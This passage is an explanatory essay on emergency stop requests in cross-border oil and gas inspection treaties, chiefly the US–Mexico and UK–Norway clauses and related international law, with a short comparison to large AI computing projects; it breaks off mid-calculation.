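# Emergency requests to stop dangerous work across a border: inspection treaties, their enforcement, and large AI computing projects

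## Inspectors, jurisdiction and the ways to stop work in another country

An emergency stop request is one state's demand that the authorities of another immediately halt an activity because it threatens life or the environment. The clearest examples come from treaties on oil and gas fields that lie across a sea boundary. Britain and Norway signed one for the Frigg gas field in 1976 and a general one in 2005. The United States and Mexico signed theirs in 2012. All three treaties allow inspectors from one country to board platforms that operate under the other's law, and set out what should happen if a visiting inspector sees something dangerous.

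Suppose a Mexican inspector is aboard a drilling platform on the US side of the boundary in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew is pumping drilling mud into the well. The weight of this heavy fluid holds back the oil and gas in the rock. The inspector notices more mud coming up than going down, and the well keeps flowing after the pumps stop. Drillers treat this as a sign of a kick, meaning that oil or gas has begun to push into the well. Crews bring most kicks under control. If they fail, the result is a blowout, an uncontrolled rush of oil or gas that can burn the platform, kill the people on it and pollute the coasts of both countries.

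The Mexican inspector wants the drilling to stop. Mexico is the inspecting state because its inspector sees the danger. The United States is the host state because it has legal authority over the platform and the operator, the company that runs it.

### Why she has no power of her own

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make rules, to judge cases under them and to enforce them. International law is strictest about enforcement. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state". The ruling came in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"*, a dispute over Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision. The judges left states much freer to act at home, where a court may sometimes try a case about events abroad. So Mexico might conceivably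 bring a case in its own courts over what happened on the platform, but it cannot send an official to shut down the well.

The seabed under the platform is part of the US continental shelf, which is not quite US territory. A country's continental shelf is the seabed and subsoil beyond its territorial sea, out to 200 nautical miles from the coast and in places further. Part VI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (published by the United Nations as *Continental Shelf*) gives the coastal state narrower rights there than it has on land. It may explore the shelf and exploit its natural resources, but these rights do not extend to the water or air above. The rights are exclusive, so only the coastal state may authorise and regulate drilling, and nobody else may drill without its express consent. Another article of the Convention (reprinted by the Nippon Foundation) gives the coastal state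 exclusive jurisdiction over the installations themselves, expressly including health and safety law. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it claims the same rights over its shelf under customary international law.

The inspector therefore has no more authority over the drill floor than any other visitor, unless the United States has agreed otherwise. The *Lotus* judges allowed a state to act abroad under "a permissive rule derived from international custom or from a convention". A convention is a treaty, and by signing one the host state consents in advance to acts it could otherwise refuse.

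The treaty's wording determines how much a country consents to. A right to come aboard, read the records and watch the work does not include a right to give orders. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the US agency that leases the seabed for drilling, publishes the 2012 *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Mexican States*. Article 3 leaves each country's jurisdiction over its own continental shelf unchanged. According to a separate BOEM summary, each country regulates activity on its own side of the boundary and may inspect activity under the agreement on the other side.

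### One reservoir, two regulators

States rarely invite foreign inspectors onto their installations. Oil and gas fields that cross a border are the exception, because production lowers the pressure around a well and draws gas from both sides of the border. *The unitisation agreement* (2018), Trude Meland's history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes this problem at Frigg, a field that the French company Elf discovered in 1971 on the line between the British and Norwegian continental shelves. The rock there was so permeable that nobody could have separated Norwegian from British gas, and Norway feared that the British side would start producing first and drain the whole field.

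The industry's remedy is unitisation, in which the companies with rights in a shared field develop it jointly under a common plan, usually with a single operator, and divide the costs and revenues in agreed proportions. BOEM also argues for unitisation on safety grounds, because avoiding unnecessary wells reduces the risk to the environment.

Reaching agreement on Frigg took years, partly because the companies wanted different things. Meland recounts that the three French companies on the Norwegian side also held the whole British share, so they would earn money wherever the gas came up, and taxes were lower on the British side. Norway's strongest argument was the 1965 boundary treaty, in which both governments had promised to seek agreement on any shared field. When the deal was nearly done, the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1975) that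 it would be the first international unitisation agreement for an offshore gasfield, and he listed inspection among its subjects, along with jurisdiction and tax.

The layout of the field shows why. An annex to the Frigg treaty, which the United Nations published as *Agreement relating to the exploitation of the Frigg Field Reservoir* (1978), places a drilling platform and a combined treatment and compressor platform on the Norwegian shelf. It places a second drilling platform, a treatment platform, the living quarters and a flare column on the British shelf. The quarters platform was meant to stand entirely in British waters, but ten metres of one corner stuck out into the Norwegian sector, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *French oil merger*. The governments agreed on a practical border halfway along the bridge between two of the treatment platforms, where a sign marked it.

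Someone at Frigg could thus sleep under British safety law and cross the bridge to work under Norwegian law. A fire at the Norwegian end would have threatened people at the British end, but normally only Norway could have ordered the burning platform to shut down. Pollution would also have been a shared problem, and the two governments agreed to make every effort to keep the field from damaging the coast, vessels or fishing gear of any country.

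The 2005 treaty extended the Frigg approach to cross-boundary petroleum projects in general. Petroleum News' *Norway, Britain treaty designed to stimulate North Sea development* reported joint approval of two small fields, Blane and Enoch, after the signing. The treaty took effect on 10 July 2007, according to the UK Government's *Framework agreement between the UK and Norway concerning cross-boundary petroleum co-operation* (2007).

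### Four ways to stop the work

Under Article 18 of the agreement that BOEM publishes, the Mexican inspector asks her counterpart in the host state, the United States, to halt the operations. He has jurisdiction, so he gives the order, as far as US law authorises him to. Her message is a stop request, and his binding instruction to the operator is a stop order. Because the order comes from him, the United States never has to accept a command from a foreign official on its own continental shelf. The drawback is that stopping the work depends on a second person, who must be within reach, understand what she has seen and have the power to act on it.

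Britain and Norway went further in their 2005 treaty, published as the UK Government's *Framework Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2006). An inspector of either government may personally order an immediate halt when there is no time for the inspectors to consult each other. The Frigg treaty already contained such a power. This arrangement is faster, but the host state gives up more control, because one foreign official can stop work on a platform. It probably helps that Britain and Norway had shared fields for decades by 2005.

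States can also hand the decision to an international body. For example, the Council of the International Seabed Authority may issue emergency orders that suspend mining on the deep seabed, beyond any country's continental shelf. No single government then controls the outcome, but the members have to assemble and agree, which takes longer than a conversation between two inspectors. The US–Mexico agreement sets up a joint commission with one representative from each country, but the commission deals with disputes and questions of interpretation and cannot stop work on a platform in an emergency.

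While a case is pending, an international court can temporarily order a state to do something, or to stop doing it, so that the final judgment does not come too late to matter. International lawyers call these orders provisional measures. The order goes to the state, not to the company on the platform, and a government must first bring a case that the court has authority to hear. Even a quick court takes days or weeks, while a kick can become a blowout within hours.

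Unlike these powers, a warning does not oblige anyone to stop work. The Mexican inspector can tell the platform manager what she has seen without a treaty, but he remains free to carry on drilling. The written notices that the two governments owe each other do not stop work either. If a company files a plan for a well within three miles of the boundary, its government must inform the other within 30 days of learning of the plan, but the notice does not delay the well.

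A consultation obliges governments to talk. Under the US–Mexico agreement, talks must begin within 20 days of a written request unless the governments agree on another date, and the request does not stop the work.

Unlike an emergency stop, which concerns particular operations and a particular danger, a permanent ban rules out a whole kind of work, whether or not anyone has seen a sign of trouble. Nobody expects banned work to start again, whereas both the 2005 and the 2012 treaties provide for resumption, the decision to let stopped work start again. The nearest thing to a permanent ban in the Gulf was a long moratorium. In 2000 the United States and Mexico closed a strip along their boundary to drilling, and in 2012 they agreed to reopen it once the new treaty took effect.

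### Large computing projects

A large computing project is the training, testing or running of an advanced AI system on many thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre or a few. Its legal position resembles the platform's: the machines are subject to one state's law, a dangerous system could harm people in other states, and an outsider who notices a warning sign has no authority to switch anything off. The host state's position is if anything stronger, because a data centre on land is within its full territory, while the platform is on a continental shelf where the state has limited rights. A data centre also has no shared reservoir beneath it to push two governments into a treaty.

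### Acting before anyone can prove the danger

Emergency stops of every kind do the most good before anyone can prove they were needed. The flowing well in the Gulf could have a harmless cause. Rock that took in mud under pressure can release it when the pumps stop, which for a while looks much like a kick. The crew could watch longer to find out, but if it is a kick, more gas enters the well while they watch. By the time everyone on board agrees, an order to stop may come too late to be useful.

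Clear evidence of danger tends to appear only once the damage is done. Statfjord B is a Norwegian platform on another field that straddles the UK–Norway boundary. The Maritime Executive's *Leak Prompts Close Look at Pipe Corrosion on Older North Sea Platforms* (2023) reports that Norway's safety regulator ordered the operator, Equinor, to review its maintenance of steel pipes after an investigation of two dangerous gas leaks. By then a pipe had corroded through, which was stronger evidence than anyone could have demanded the day before the leak.

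Governments sometimes act before the facts are settled, as they did at the Frigg gas field. Meland traces the long dispute over how much of the gas was Norwegian. One consultant's early figure was 51 per cent and another's was 69. The final report, more than two years late, put it at 60.82 per cent, and production had already begun on the British side by the time both governments accepted that figure. The delay did little harm, because the treaty let production go ahead on provisional shares and required later deliveries to make up for any error. Nothing can make up for a death in a blowout that an inspector saw coming and was not allowed to prevent.

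A mistaken order to stop work can also do harm. A halted platform loses money by the hour, and a careless order can make the well more dangerous, since the crew may need to keep pumping heavier mud to hold the gas back. Norway's worry about who would produce first also shows how much a government might gain from delaying its neighbour. Unitisation removes much of that temptation because companies on both sides lose income when a shared field stops, so a state that raises a false alarm shares the loss. That probably makes its requests easier to believe.

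The British–Norwegian and US–Mexican oil and gas treaties both allow work to be stopped without proof, as long as a stop "appears" necessary to avert the danger. The two governments consult afterwards.

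## What the cross-border oil and gas treaties say

The US–Mexico and UK–Norway agreements each give a visiting inspector two ways to act on a danger. Under the ordinary procedure, the inspector asks a colleague from the host state to enforce the safety rules. In urgent cases, an emergency clause allows a stop before the governments have consulted. The ordinary procedures match almost word for word, but the emergency clauses differ on who orders the stop, which dangers count, and who must be unreachable before the clause can be used.

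### Article 18 of the US–Mexico agreement

Under Article 18, in the text that the US State Department released, the Mexican inspector may inspect only facilities in a unit area, the zone over a shared reservoir that both countries have approved for joint development. Her access to the platform also depends on national law and on procedures that the two countries had not yet written when they signed the treaty in 2012. The executive agencies, which the two governments designate to run the treaty, are responsible for writing those procedures.

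Paragraph 4 deals with ordinary problems. If she finds, for example, that the crew has skipped its tests of a gas detector, she may ask her US counterpart to use his powers to enforce the safety and environmental standards. He may refuse. This or any other disagreement between them goes to the executive agencies. The paragraph sets the agencies no deadline, and drilling can continue in the meantime.

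Paragraph 5 covers emergencies. It applies when a stop appears necessary to avert a risk to life, serious injury or significant damage to the environment, and the circumstances leave the inspectors no chance to consult the executive agencies. If the Mexican inspector then asks for a stop, the inspector with jurisdiction "shall, as authorized under national law, order the immediate cessation" of some or all of the work. A partial stop is useful on a flowing well, because the inspector can halt the drilling and leave the mud pumps running.

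Both inspectors must immediately tell the agencies what has happened and why, no later than four hours after the order. The agencies then consult at once about how to deal with the danger. The paragraph also preserves the right of "each Party" to let the facilities start work again. Because the agreement leaves jurisdiction unchanged, the sensible reading is that each government decides for its own side, although the literal wording would allow Mexico to restart a US platform.

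Because of the condition about the agencies, the emergency clause would hardly ever apply if both agencies kept a duty officer awake all night, since the inspectors could nearly always consult them. The Mexican inspector would then have to rely on paragraph 4, under which her colleague may refuse. This may do little harm if the duty officers can decide in minutes. If they can only take a message, an inspector would be better off reaching nobody, because reaching someone could prevent her from using the emergency clause without getting her a decision.

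### To whom must the danger appear?

Paragraph 5 opens with the words "If it appears that it is necessary" but does not specify to whom. This usually will not matter, because two trained inspectors will usually agree about the same well. It matters when the Mexican inspector thinks fluid from the rock is entering the well (a kick) and her US colleague thinks the rock is only returning drilling mud it had absorbed. The wording leaves unclear whether he must stop the work because she requests it, or only if he agrees that there is a danger.

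There is a good case that her request is enough. In paragraph 4 the drafters allowed for a refusal and set out what follows it. In paragraph 5 they wrote that the host's inspector "shall" order the stop, and they did not provide for a refusal. The phrase "it appears" also occurs in paragraph 4, where an inspector may make a request whenever it appears that circumstances warrant one. There it must mean "it appears to her", because she decides whether to ask, and readers of a treaty normally expect a phrase to keep its meaning across paragraphs.

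The purpose of the clause supports the same reading. A US inspector who is himself convinced of the danger has little need of a foreign request, because he can presumably use his powers under US law. If paragraph 5 applied only when he agreed, it would merely require him to use those powers. The United States also risks little by deferring to the foreign inspector, because it can authorise resumption whenever it likes.

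The opposing argument rests on the sentence's structure, which makes the apparent danger and the request separate requirements. If the request always proved the danger, the drafters could have left the danger out. The duty to give the order also falls on the host's inspector, and a person with a conditional duty ordinarily has to judge whether the condition is met. A defender of the Mexican inspector could answer that the danger requirement would still matter, because it limits when she may properly ask.

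The UK–Norway clause applies when a stop appears necessary "to an Inspector of either Government". Paragraph 4 of the US–Mexico agreement follows that clause so closely that the drafters very probably worked from it. They kept "appears" but left out the reference to an inspector. They may have done this on purpose, or only because they had moved the power to give the order and had to rewrite the sentence.

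The phrase about national law is the strongest point for the host's inspector. If US law lets him stop only work he himself judges dangerous, he cannot lawfully stop it because a visitor believes it is dangerous, whatever "appears" means in the treaty.

The wording alone probably favors the Mexican inspector's position. It is hard to explain why the drafters wrote "may request" in one paragraph and "shall order" in the next if the host's inspector was meant to have discretion under both. A compromise reading would require him to act unless her request is plainly groundless. This would give effect to every word, although the text doesn't state it. The Spanish text is equally authentic, so English grammar cannot settle the question by itself.

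If the inspector who receives the request still refuses, the only remedy is paragraph 4, which refers "any disagreement" between inspectors to the executive agencies. That wording is broad enough to include a dispute over an emergency stop. But paragraph 5 applies only when the inspectors cannot consult the agencies, so the remedy is unavailable when the requesting inspector needs it and may become available only after the blowout.

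### Article 1.6 of the UK–Norway agreement

Britain and Norway avoided this problem by naming the person who has to be convinced. Under Article 1.6 of their 2005 treaty, as the UK Government printed it, an inspector of either government may order an immediate halt if it appears to that inspector "necessary or expedient" to avert an incident that puts life at risk or threatens serious injury, or to limit the consequences of such an incident. "Expedient" is a low bar, since it covers a halt that would help but isn't essential. The word "may" permits a halt without requiring one, so an inspector who sees the danger and doesn't order a halt has not broken the clause.

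The Norwegian foreign ministry (Utenriksdepartementet) described the treaty's ordinary procedure to parliament in *Om samtykke til inngåelse av en rammeavtale av 4. april 2005* (2005). An inspector who discovers a danger or an irregularity on an installation under the other side's authority must urge the other side's inspector to act. She may order a stop without consulting him first only in certain situations. The ministry adds that the inspector who gave the order must report it to both governments, a detail that the treaty's wording leaves unclear.

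An inspector can use the emergency power only when "time and circumstances" do not allow the two inspectors to consult each other. Suppose a British inspector on a Norwegian platform sees what she takes for a kick and telephones her Norwegian colleague. If he does not answer, she can stop the work. If he answers and tells her to wait, they have consulted, and on a strict reading she can then only refer the disagreement to the authorities of the two countries. She could reply that the clause mentions time as well as circumstances, and that there is no time to consult a colleague who wants an hour to think while the well is flowing. That seems a fair argument, but she would have to make it to the drilling crew during the emergency.

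The power exists "whether the danger is immediate or not". This can be reconciled with this condition if the accident is weeks away but the last chance to prevent it is too near to leave time for a telephone call. For example, a crew may be about to cement a cracked length of pipe into a well. The pipe could hold for months, but by the end of the shift nobody will be able to get it out.

The British–Norwegian power also extends beyond platforms to operations connected with any cross-boundary project, including pipelines between the two countries and fields on one side that companies develop from an installation on the other. The Norwegian ministry expected the first pipeline under the treaty to be Langeled South, which runs from the Sleipner field in the Norwegian sector to Easington in Yorkshire. The treaty defines that pipeline as ending just past its receiving equipment inside the Easington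 terminal. Read literally, the stop clause would let a Norwegian inspector halt operations on British soil, because it makes no exception for equipment on land.

Letting either inspector give the order also has an advantage for pipelines. According to the ministry, the two governments disagreed about who has jurisdiction under international law over a pipeline that crosses another state's shelf, and they left parts of that question to be settled project by project. A stop under Article 1.6 does not depend on the answer, but the US–Mexico clause requires an "Inspector with jurisdiction", so a dispute about jurisdiction could delay the stop.

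### The two emergency clauses compared

| | US–Mexico, 2012: Article 18, paragraph 5 | UK–Norway, 2005: Article 1.6, paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | The host state's inspector, at the other inspector's request | An inspector of either government, alone |
| Duty or choice | Duty, as far as national law gives the power | Choice |
| Who must see the danger | Unclear | The inspector who gives the order |
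| Harms that count | Risk to life, serious injury, significant environmental damage | Risk to life, serious injury |
| Whom the inspectors must be unable to consult | The two executive agencies | Each other |
| Time for reporting | Immediately, and within four hours at most | Immediately |
| What the authorities then discuss | How to deal with the danger | How to resume safely and quickly |
| Who decides on resumption | Each party keeps its right to authorise it | The clause names nobody |

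Only the US–Mexico clause mentions the environment. This makes little difference on a crowded platform, where a blowout that would pollute the sea would also kill people. It matters more if, for example, oil is leaking from an unmanned seabed wellhead many miles from the nearest crew. The visiting inspector can then request an emergency stop under the US–Mexico agreement, provided the damage is significant. Under the UK–Norway agreement, she can ask her colleague to enforce the environmental standards, but she cannot order the stop herself.

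Article 1.5 commits the British and Norwegian governments to making every effort to prevent pollution, and it requires their authorities to develop procedures that include emergency measures. But the governments left pollution off the list of reasons for which one foreign official may stop the work.

The rows on consultation and resumption reflect how much each host state gave up. The US–Mexico clause requires the inspectors to talk to each other, because one must ask for a stop and the other must order it, and the host state is then free to lift the order. The UK–Norway clause applies when the inspectors cannot talk to each other. After a stop, the treaty requires the two governments to consult with a view to a safe and speedy restart. The Norwegian ministry went slightly further, telling parliament that the governments should try to agree on what has to happen before work restarts.

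### From Frigg to the framework agreement

The British–Norwegian power to stop work goes back at least to the Frigg treaty, signed in May 1976 and in force from July 1977. Under Article 8 of the text published by the United Nations, each government has inspectors for its own installations. Their only powers over installations on the other country's shelf are to ask that country's inspectors to act and, in an emergency, to order a halt to any or all operations in the field. Each government kept the final say over safety measures on its own side.

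The Frigg clause already contained most of the 2005 wording, including "necessary or expedient" and the phrase about dangers that are not immediate. However, it covered only accidents involving loss of life or danger to life, and serious injury was added later. It also allowed an inspector to order a stop "provided" that the authorities of both governments immediately received a report of it, so a lawyer could argue that an unreported order was invalid from the start. In 2005 the drafters moved reporting into a separate sentence, which makes it look more like a duty that follows a valid order.

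A second clause in the Frigg treaty applied the same power to the two pipelines that carried the gas to St Fergus in Scotland. An inspector from either government could stop the British pipeline, the Norwegian one or both. The treaty defined each pipeline as everything up to and including the onshore meters. So Britain had agreed, at least on paper, that Norwegian inspectors could stop equipment on British land almost thirty years before the treaty that covers Easington.

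In 1998 the two governments revised the Frigg treaty so that companies could keep using the platforms and pipelines after the field was depleted. The revised text, the Norwegian Government's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1998), keeps both stop clauses. It extends the platform clause to cover oil and gas from other fields, because an inspector's power to stop "operations in the Frigg Field" might not have applied to a Frigg platform processing gas from another field.

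By the time of the 2005 negotiations, the clause was nearly three decades old. In its account of the talks, the Norwegian ministry names jurisdiction over pipelines as a particular difficulty and reports long discussions about the exchange of information, but it does not describe the stop power as a difficulty. This is consistent with both sides regarding the power as settled practice, though the account is short and may omit smaller disputes.

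The 2006 print of the 2005 treaty carries a notice that the agreement is not in force. The treaty entered into force in July 2007, and the UK Government reissued the text that August.

The new treaty did not replace the older ones. Its stop clause covers only cross-boundary projects, which are defined to exclude anything under the earlier agreements listed in an annex. Whether a foreign inspector can stop work on an older shared field depends on the treaty for that field.

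### Other shared fields

The Statfjord treaty is the most important of these. *UK-Norwegian treaty on Statfjord* (Lavik, 2019) reports that the two governments signed it in Oslo in October 1979 and that it broadly followed the Frigg treaty. They had invented or adopted the stop clause three years earlier, so it would be a little surprising if they had dropped it while copying the rest. But the broad resemblance does not prove that the Statfjord treaty contains the clause.

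The North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA), which regulates Britain's offshore oil and gas, lists a 1979 treaty with Norway on the Murchison field and a 1992 treaty with the Netherlands on the Markham field, but it gives only their titles. The Murchison treaty is between the same two governments as the Statfjord treaty and dates from the same year, so it seems reasonably likely to contain a similar clause. The Markham treaty has a different partner and a later date, and its title gives no basis for guessing whether it contains one.

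The Greater Sunrise agreement had no such clause. Australia and Timor-Leste signed it in 2003 for two gas deposits in the Timor Sea, before they had settled their maritime boundary there. The Centre for International Law's *Agreement between the Government of Australia and the Government of the Democratic* (2003) mentions inspectors only in connection with measuring the petroleum. For safety, health and the environment, the agreement applied a single list of Australian laws to the whole unit area.

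At Frigg, the rules changed halfway across a bridge, so each side wanted a way to deal with danger at the other end. Here one set of rules covered the whole field, so there was less need for a second country's inspector to step in. But the arrangement gave Timor-Leste little influence of its own over safety. A commission could monitor how the regulators applied the laws and make recommendations, and Australia nominated two of its three members.

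One provision even barred the regulators from taking any action to withhold the supply of gas once the contracts to sell it formed part of an approved development plan. It made no exception for safety. A regulator who shut down a dangerous platform would surely have argued that he was enforcing the safety laws, which applied throughout the area, and that the lost gas was a side effect. He would probably have been right, but a buyer's lawyer could have cited the provision against him.

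### One night under both treaties

An invented incident shows how the two clauses would work. A Mexican inspector is on the US platform in the Gulf at two in the morning. Both countries have approved the unit area, and the inspection procedures are in place. The mud pumps are off but the well is still flowing, and she thinks it is a kick.

At 2.05 she warns the platform manager, who wants to watch the well for another half hour. At 2.10 she calls both executive agencies and gets a recorded message from each, which satisfies the condition that the inspectors cannot consult them. At 2.15 she wakes the US inspector in the living quarters and asks him for an emergency stop. By 2.25 he has seen the well and agrees with her. He orders the crew to stop drilling but continue any work that keeps the well under control.

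The two inspectors must now notify the agencies immediately, and by 6.25 at the latest, so they should keep ringing. Somebody answers at 4.00, and the agencies start to consult. At 8.00 the US agency decides that the well is safe and authorises the crew to resume. The Mexican agency still has doubts, but nothing in paragraph 5 allows it to keep the platform shut.

The US inspector might instead look at the well at 2.25 and see only mud coming back out of the rock. If her request is enough by itself, he must still stop the drilling, provided that US law lets him. If he has to be convinced too, he may let it continue. Under either reading, the crew will take orders from him and not from her, so if he refuses, the drilling continues until someone at the agencies intervenes.

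Suppose instead that the platform is on the Norwegian side of a shared North Sea field and the inspector aboard is British. She sees the same signs at 2.00 and gets the same answer from the platform manager at 2.05. At 2.10 she rings the Norwegian inspector, who is ashore and does not pick up. At 2.15 she orders the drilling to stop, in her own name. She reports to the authorities of both countries immediately, because this treaty has no four-hour margin. The authorities then consult on how to restart the platform safely and quickly.

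She has saved ten minutes, which may matter with gas entering the well. More importantly, she did not have to find or persuade anyone. If the Norwegian inspector does pick up at 2.10 and tells her to wait for the crew to finish watching, she has to decide whether half an hour's delay counts as a consultation that time permits. The Mexican inspector instead has trouble when her colleague cannot come to the telephone, because only he can give the order and she can do no more than issue a warning.

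The leaking wellhead on the seabed gives the opposite result. At 2.15 the Mexican inspector can still ask for an emergency stop, because significant damage to the environment is enough to justify the request, while the British inspector can only leave a message.

### Procedures, shared units and the record of use

The British–Norwegian clause has applied to real projects. Besides Langeled South, the Norwegian ministry named the small Blane and Enoch fields as the first that the 2005 treaty would govern, and the NSTA lists an exchange of letters between the governments about each field in 2006. It is harder to establish whether an inspector has ever used the power. The ministry's explanation of Article 1.6 mentions no earlier stop, although the Frigg clause had by then been in force for 28 years. This is weak evidence that the power had not been used, because the explanation is only a paragraph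 long and was written to explain the text.

A stop could also happen without the public hearing of it. Under both treaties the inspectors report to the authorities, and neither clause requires anyone to publish the report. The US–Mexico agreement also requires both governments, as far as their laws permit, to protect information that the other has marked as confidential. A lack of published cases would therefore not show that inspectors had never used these powers, and it would be even weaker evidence about whether the threat of a stop had made operators more careful.

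Before anyone can use the US–Mexico clause as intended, the executive agencies must agree on inspection procedures and approve a shared unit. The treaty as signed in February 2012 cannot show whether they went on to do either. The negotiators set no deadline for the inspection procedures, although they allowed 90 days from the treaty's entry into force to set up the joint commission and gave the commission 180 days from the adoption of its rules to arrange for experts and arbitration.

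A shared unit may never be formed, even where a reservoir does cross the boundary. If the companies do not agree on a plan within six months, each government must require its own company to submit one, and the agencies then have 90 days to approve a plan. If they fail, the joint commission gets another 90 days. After that, either country may let its own company exploit the reservoir separately, subject to an estimate of how much oil and gas lies on each side. Two operators would then draw on one reservoir from opposite sides of the boundary. With no approved unit area, Article 18 would give the Mexican inspector no right to board the US platform.

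## When an emergency request may be made

An inspector who is entitled to be aboard must still decide whether what she sees justifies a stop. The emergency clauses set a threshold for that decision with three parts: the kind of harm she fears, how urgent the decision is, and how confident she must be that the harm will happen. A clause can be strict on one part and lax on another. The US–Mexico and UK–Norway clauses, for example, cover only a short list of harms and apply only when consultation is impossible, but they require very little confidence that the harm will happen.

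### What the words of the two clauses demand

Neither clause mentions property or lost production. If a fire threatens an empty platform and is unlikely to spill oil, neither treaty allows an emergency stop, however valuable the platform is. Under both clauses, the harm does not have to cross the boundary. A Mexican inspector may ask for a stop to protect an American driller on an American platform, although the agreement that BOEM publishes describes inspection as a way for each country to safeguard its own interests.

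The US–Mexico clause also covers "significant" damage to the environment, but the agreement does not define "significant". The best guide is probably the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law. In that text, significant harm must be more than "detectable" and measurable by objective standards, but it need not be "serious" or "substantial". An oil slick that closes a fishery would meet this threshold, while a film of diesel that disperses overnight probably would not.

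A request can be urgent because an accident is imminent or because the decision cannot wait. The British–Norwegian clause requires only the second kind of urgency. An inspector may act "whether the danger is immediate or not", so long as there is no time to talk to her colleague before deciding. The US–Mexico clause omits that phrase, but it still seems to cover dangers that are not immediate, because the only urgency it mentions is that circumstances prevent the inspectors from consulting the agencies. An operator's lawyer could argue that the drafters left the phrase out because they wanted only immediate dangers to count, but that reading adds a condition the clause does not state.

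The words "it appears" mean that the inspector does not need to be certain. She can act on how the signs look at the time, and she has not misused the clause if the well turns out to be sound. The word "necessary" limits her, because a stop is not necessary if something milder would work. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly when Hungary claimed that ecological dangers entitled it to end a 1977 treaty on dams across the Danube. According to the Commission's commentary, the court rejected the claim and pointed to other means of dealing with a vague "peril". On a platform, an inspector should not ask for a full halt if closing one valve would remove the danger. Under the British–Norwegian wording, "necessary or expedient", she could still order the halt as a sensible precaution.

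Under the US–Mexico clause, a stop must appear necessary to avert "risk to life". The inspector therefore only has to think that a stop is needed to remove a risk of death, not that a death is likely. The drafters presumably meant a risk greater than the one regulators accepted when they approved the work, since all drilling carries some risk to life and a literal reading would justify halting any of it. They did not say how much greater the risk must be.

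### Slower rules in general international law

A state without an inspection treaty has to rely on slower rules. Article 11 of the Commission's 2001 articles applies when a state has "reasonable grounds to believe" that an activity across the border may involve a risk of significant harm to it, and has received no notification. That state must send a documented explanation, and the host state then reviews its own assessment. If the host state still sees no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons, and the two states consult if the first state is not satisfied with them. During the consultations, paragraph 3 requires the host state, if asked, to introduce feasible measures against the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

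A state making an emergency request needs grounds to believe that there may be a risk. The International Law Commission's commentary raises this seemingly very low standard by calling for a "serious and substantiated belief". One reason it gives is that the host state may have to suspend its plans. The strength of belief required therefore depends partly on what the host state stands to lose.

The Commission also decided to judge risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. A host state therefore cannot answer a request merely by showing that its own officials honestly saw no danger. The question took years to settle. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts that in 1989 Julio Barbosa, his predecessor as the Commission's special rapporteur, proposed holding the host state accountable only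 if it knew of the risk or had the means of knowing. A later version presumed that the state knew, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This did not satisfy developing countries, because a foreign company there might control both a plant and the knowledge of its dangers, as at the chemical plant in Bhopal.

Article 11 still falls well short of an emergency power. It gives the state that may be harmed no veto, and it doesn't specify who decides whether a suspension is appropriate or how long a reasonable period lasts. Article 17 of the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) covers emergencies, but it only obliges the host state to notify its neighbours by the fastest means it has and to share what it knows. It does not give them the right to demand that the work stop.

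The articles also apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission wanted to exclude the cross-border effects of monetary and social policy. According to its commentary, the articles cover the danger that stockpiled weapons explode in storage, but not the danger that an army fires them. The articles would cover a data centre fire that sent toxic smoke over a border. It is much less clear whether they cover harm from what an AI system tells people or does over a network.

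The articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly annexed them to a resolution in 2007 and has commended them to governments several times since. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) contains another such draft resolution, which the Assembly's legal committee adopted without a vote. The draft invites comments on whether to turn the articles into a convention and puts the subject back on the agenda for the 82nd session, which opens in 2027.

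The articles draw on a duty that does bind states, the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders. A climate resolution of the United Nations (2026) repeats this duty and its stringent standard of care. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with the United States voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. However, a general duty to prevent harm does not establish that a state must suspend work whenever a neighbour asks during consultations. A government claiming that would need better authority than the 2001 articles.

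The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), a treaty in force since August 2014, binds only its parties and covers only rivers, lakes and the groundwater connected to them. A state planning works that may have a significant adverse effect on a neighbour must notify it and wait six months for a reply. The neighbour can have another six months if it finds the plans especially difficult to evaluate. If it objects, with a documented explanation, Article 17(3) lets it request a further six-month standstill while the two states negotiate. It must make that request when it objects. Together, these periods could delay construction of a dam by 18 months.

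The standstill covers only planned works. Once the dam is operating, Article 17 no longer applies, though a neighbour with reasonable grounds for concern can insist on consultations about its safety. Under Article 19, a state that urgently needs the works to protect public health or safety may go ahead at once, despite the standstill. The Convention defines an emergency far more narrowly than the oil and gas clauses do. The harm must be serious and either present or imminent, and it must arise suddenly, so a pipe that has been corroding for years might not qualify until it burst.

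### Ships in port

Port inspections work at a pace closer to that on an oil platform. European countries and Canada coordinate theirs under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an arrangement between their maritime authorities. An inspector who boards a foreign ship first checks its certificates and general condition. He needs "clear grounds" to inspect it in more detail, such as evidence that the equipment falls well short of international rules or that the crew do not know essential safety procedures. If he then finds defects that are clearly hazardous to safety, health or the environment, the port authority can detain the ship until the hazard is removed. Port authorities detain hundreds of ships a year in this way.

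The inspector thus needs stronger evidence for each more burdensome step. He can gather that evidence first because a moored ship is usually safe while he inspects it. With a flowing well, it makes more sense to stop the work first and investigate afterwards. The port inspector also has a legal advantage over the Mexican inspector because the ship has entered his own country's territory.

### Weighing the danger against the cost

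None of these rules gives a number for the degree of belief. A short calculation shows roughly what a sensible number would be. Let *p* be the probability of an accident if the work continues, *H* the harm that a stop would avert, and *C* the cost of stopping. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*, and stopping costs *C*. A stop is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *H*.

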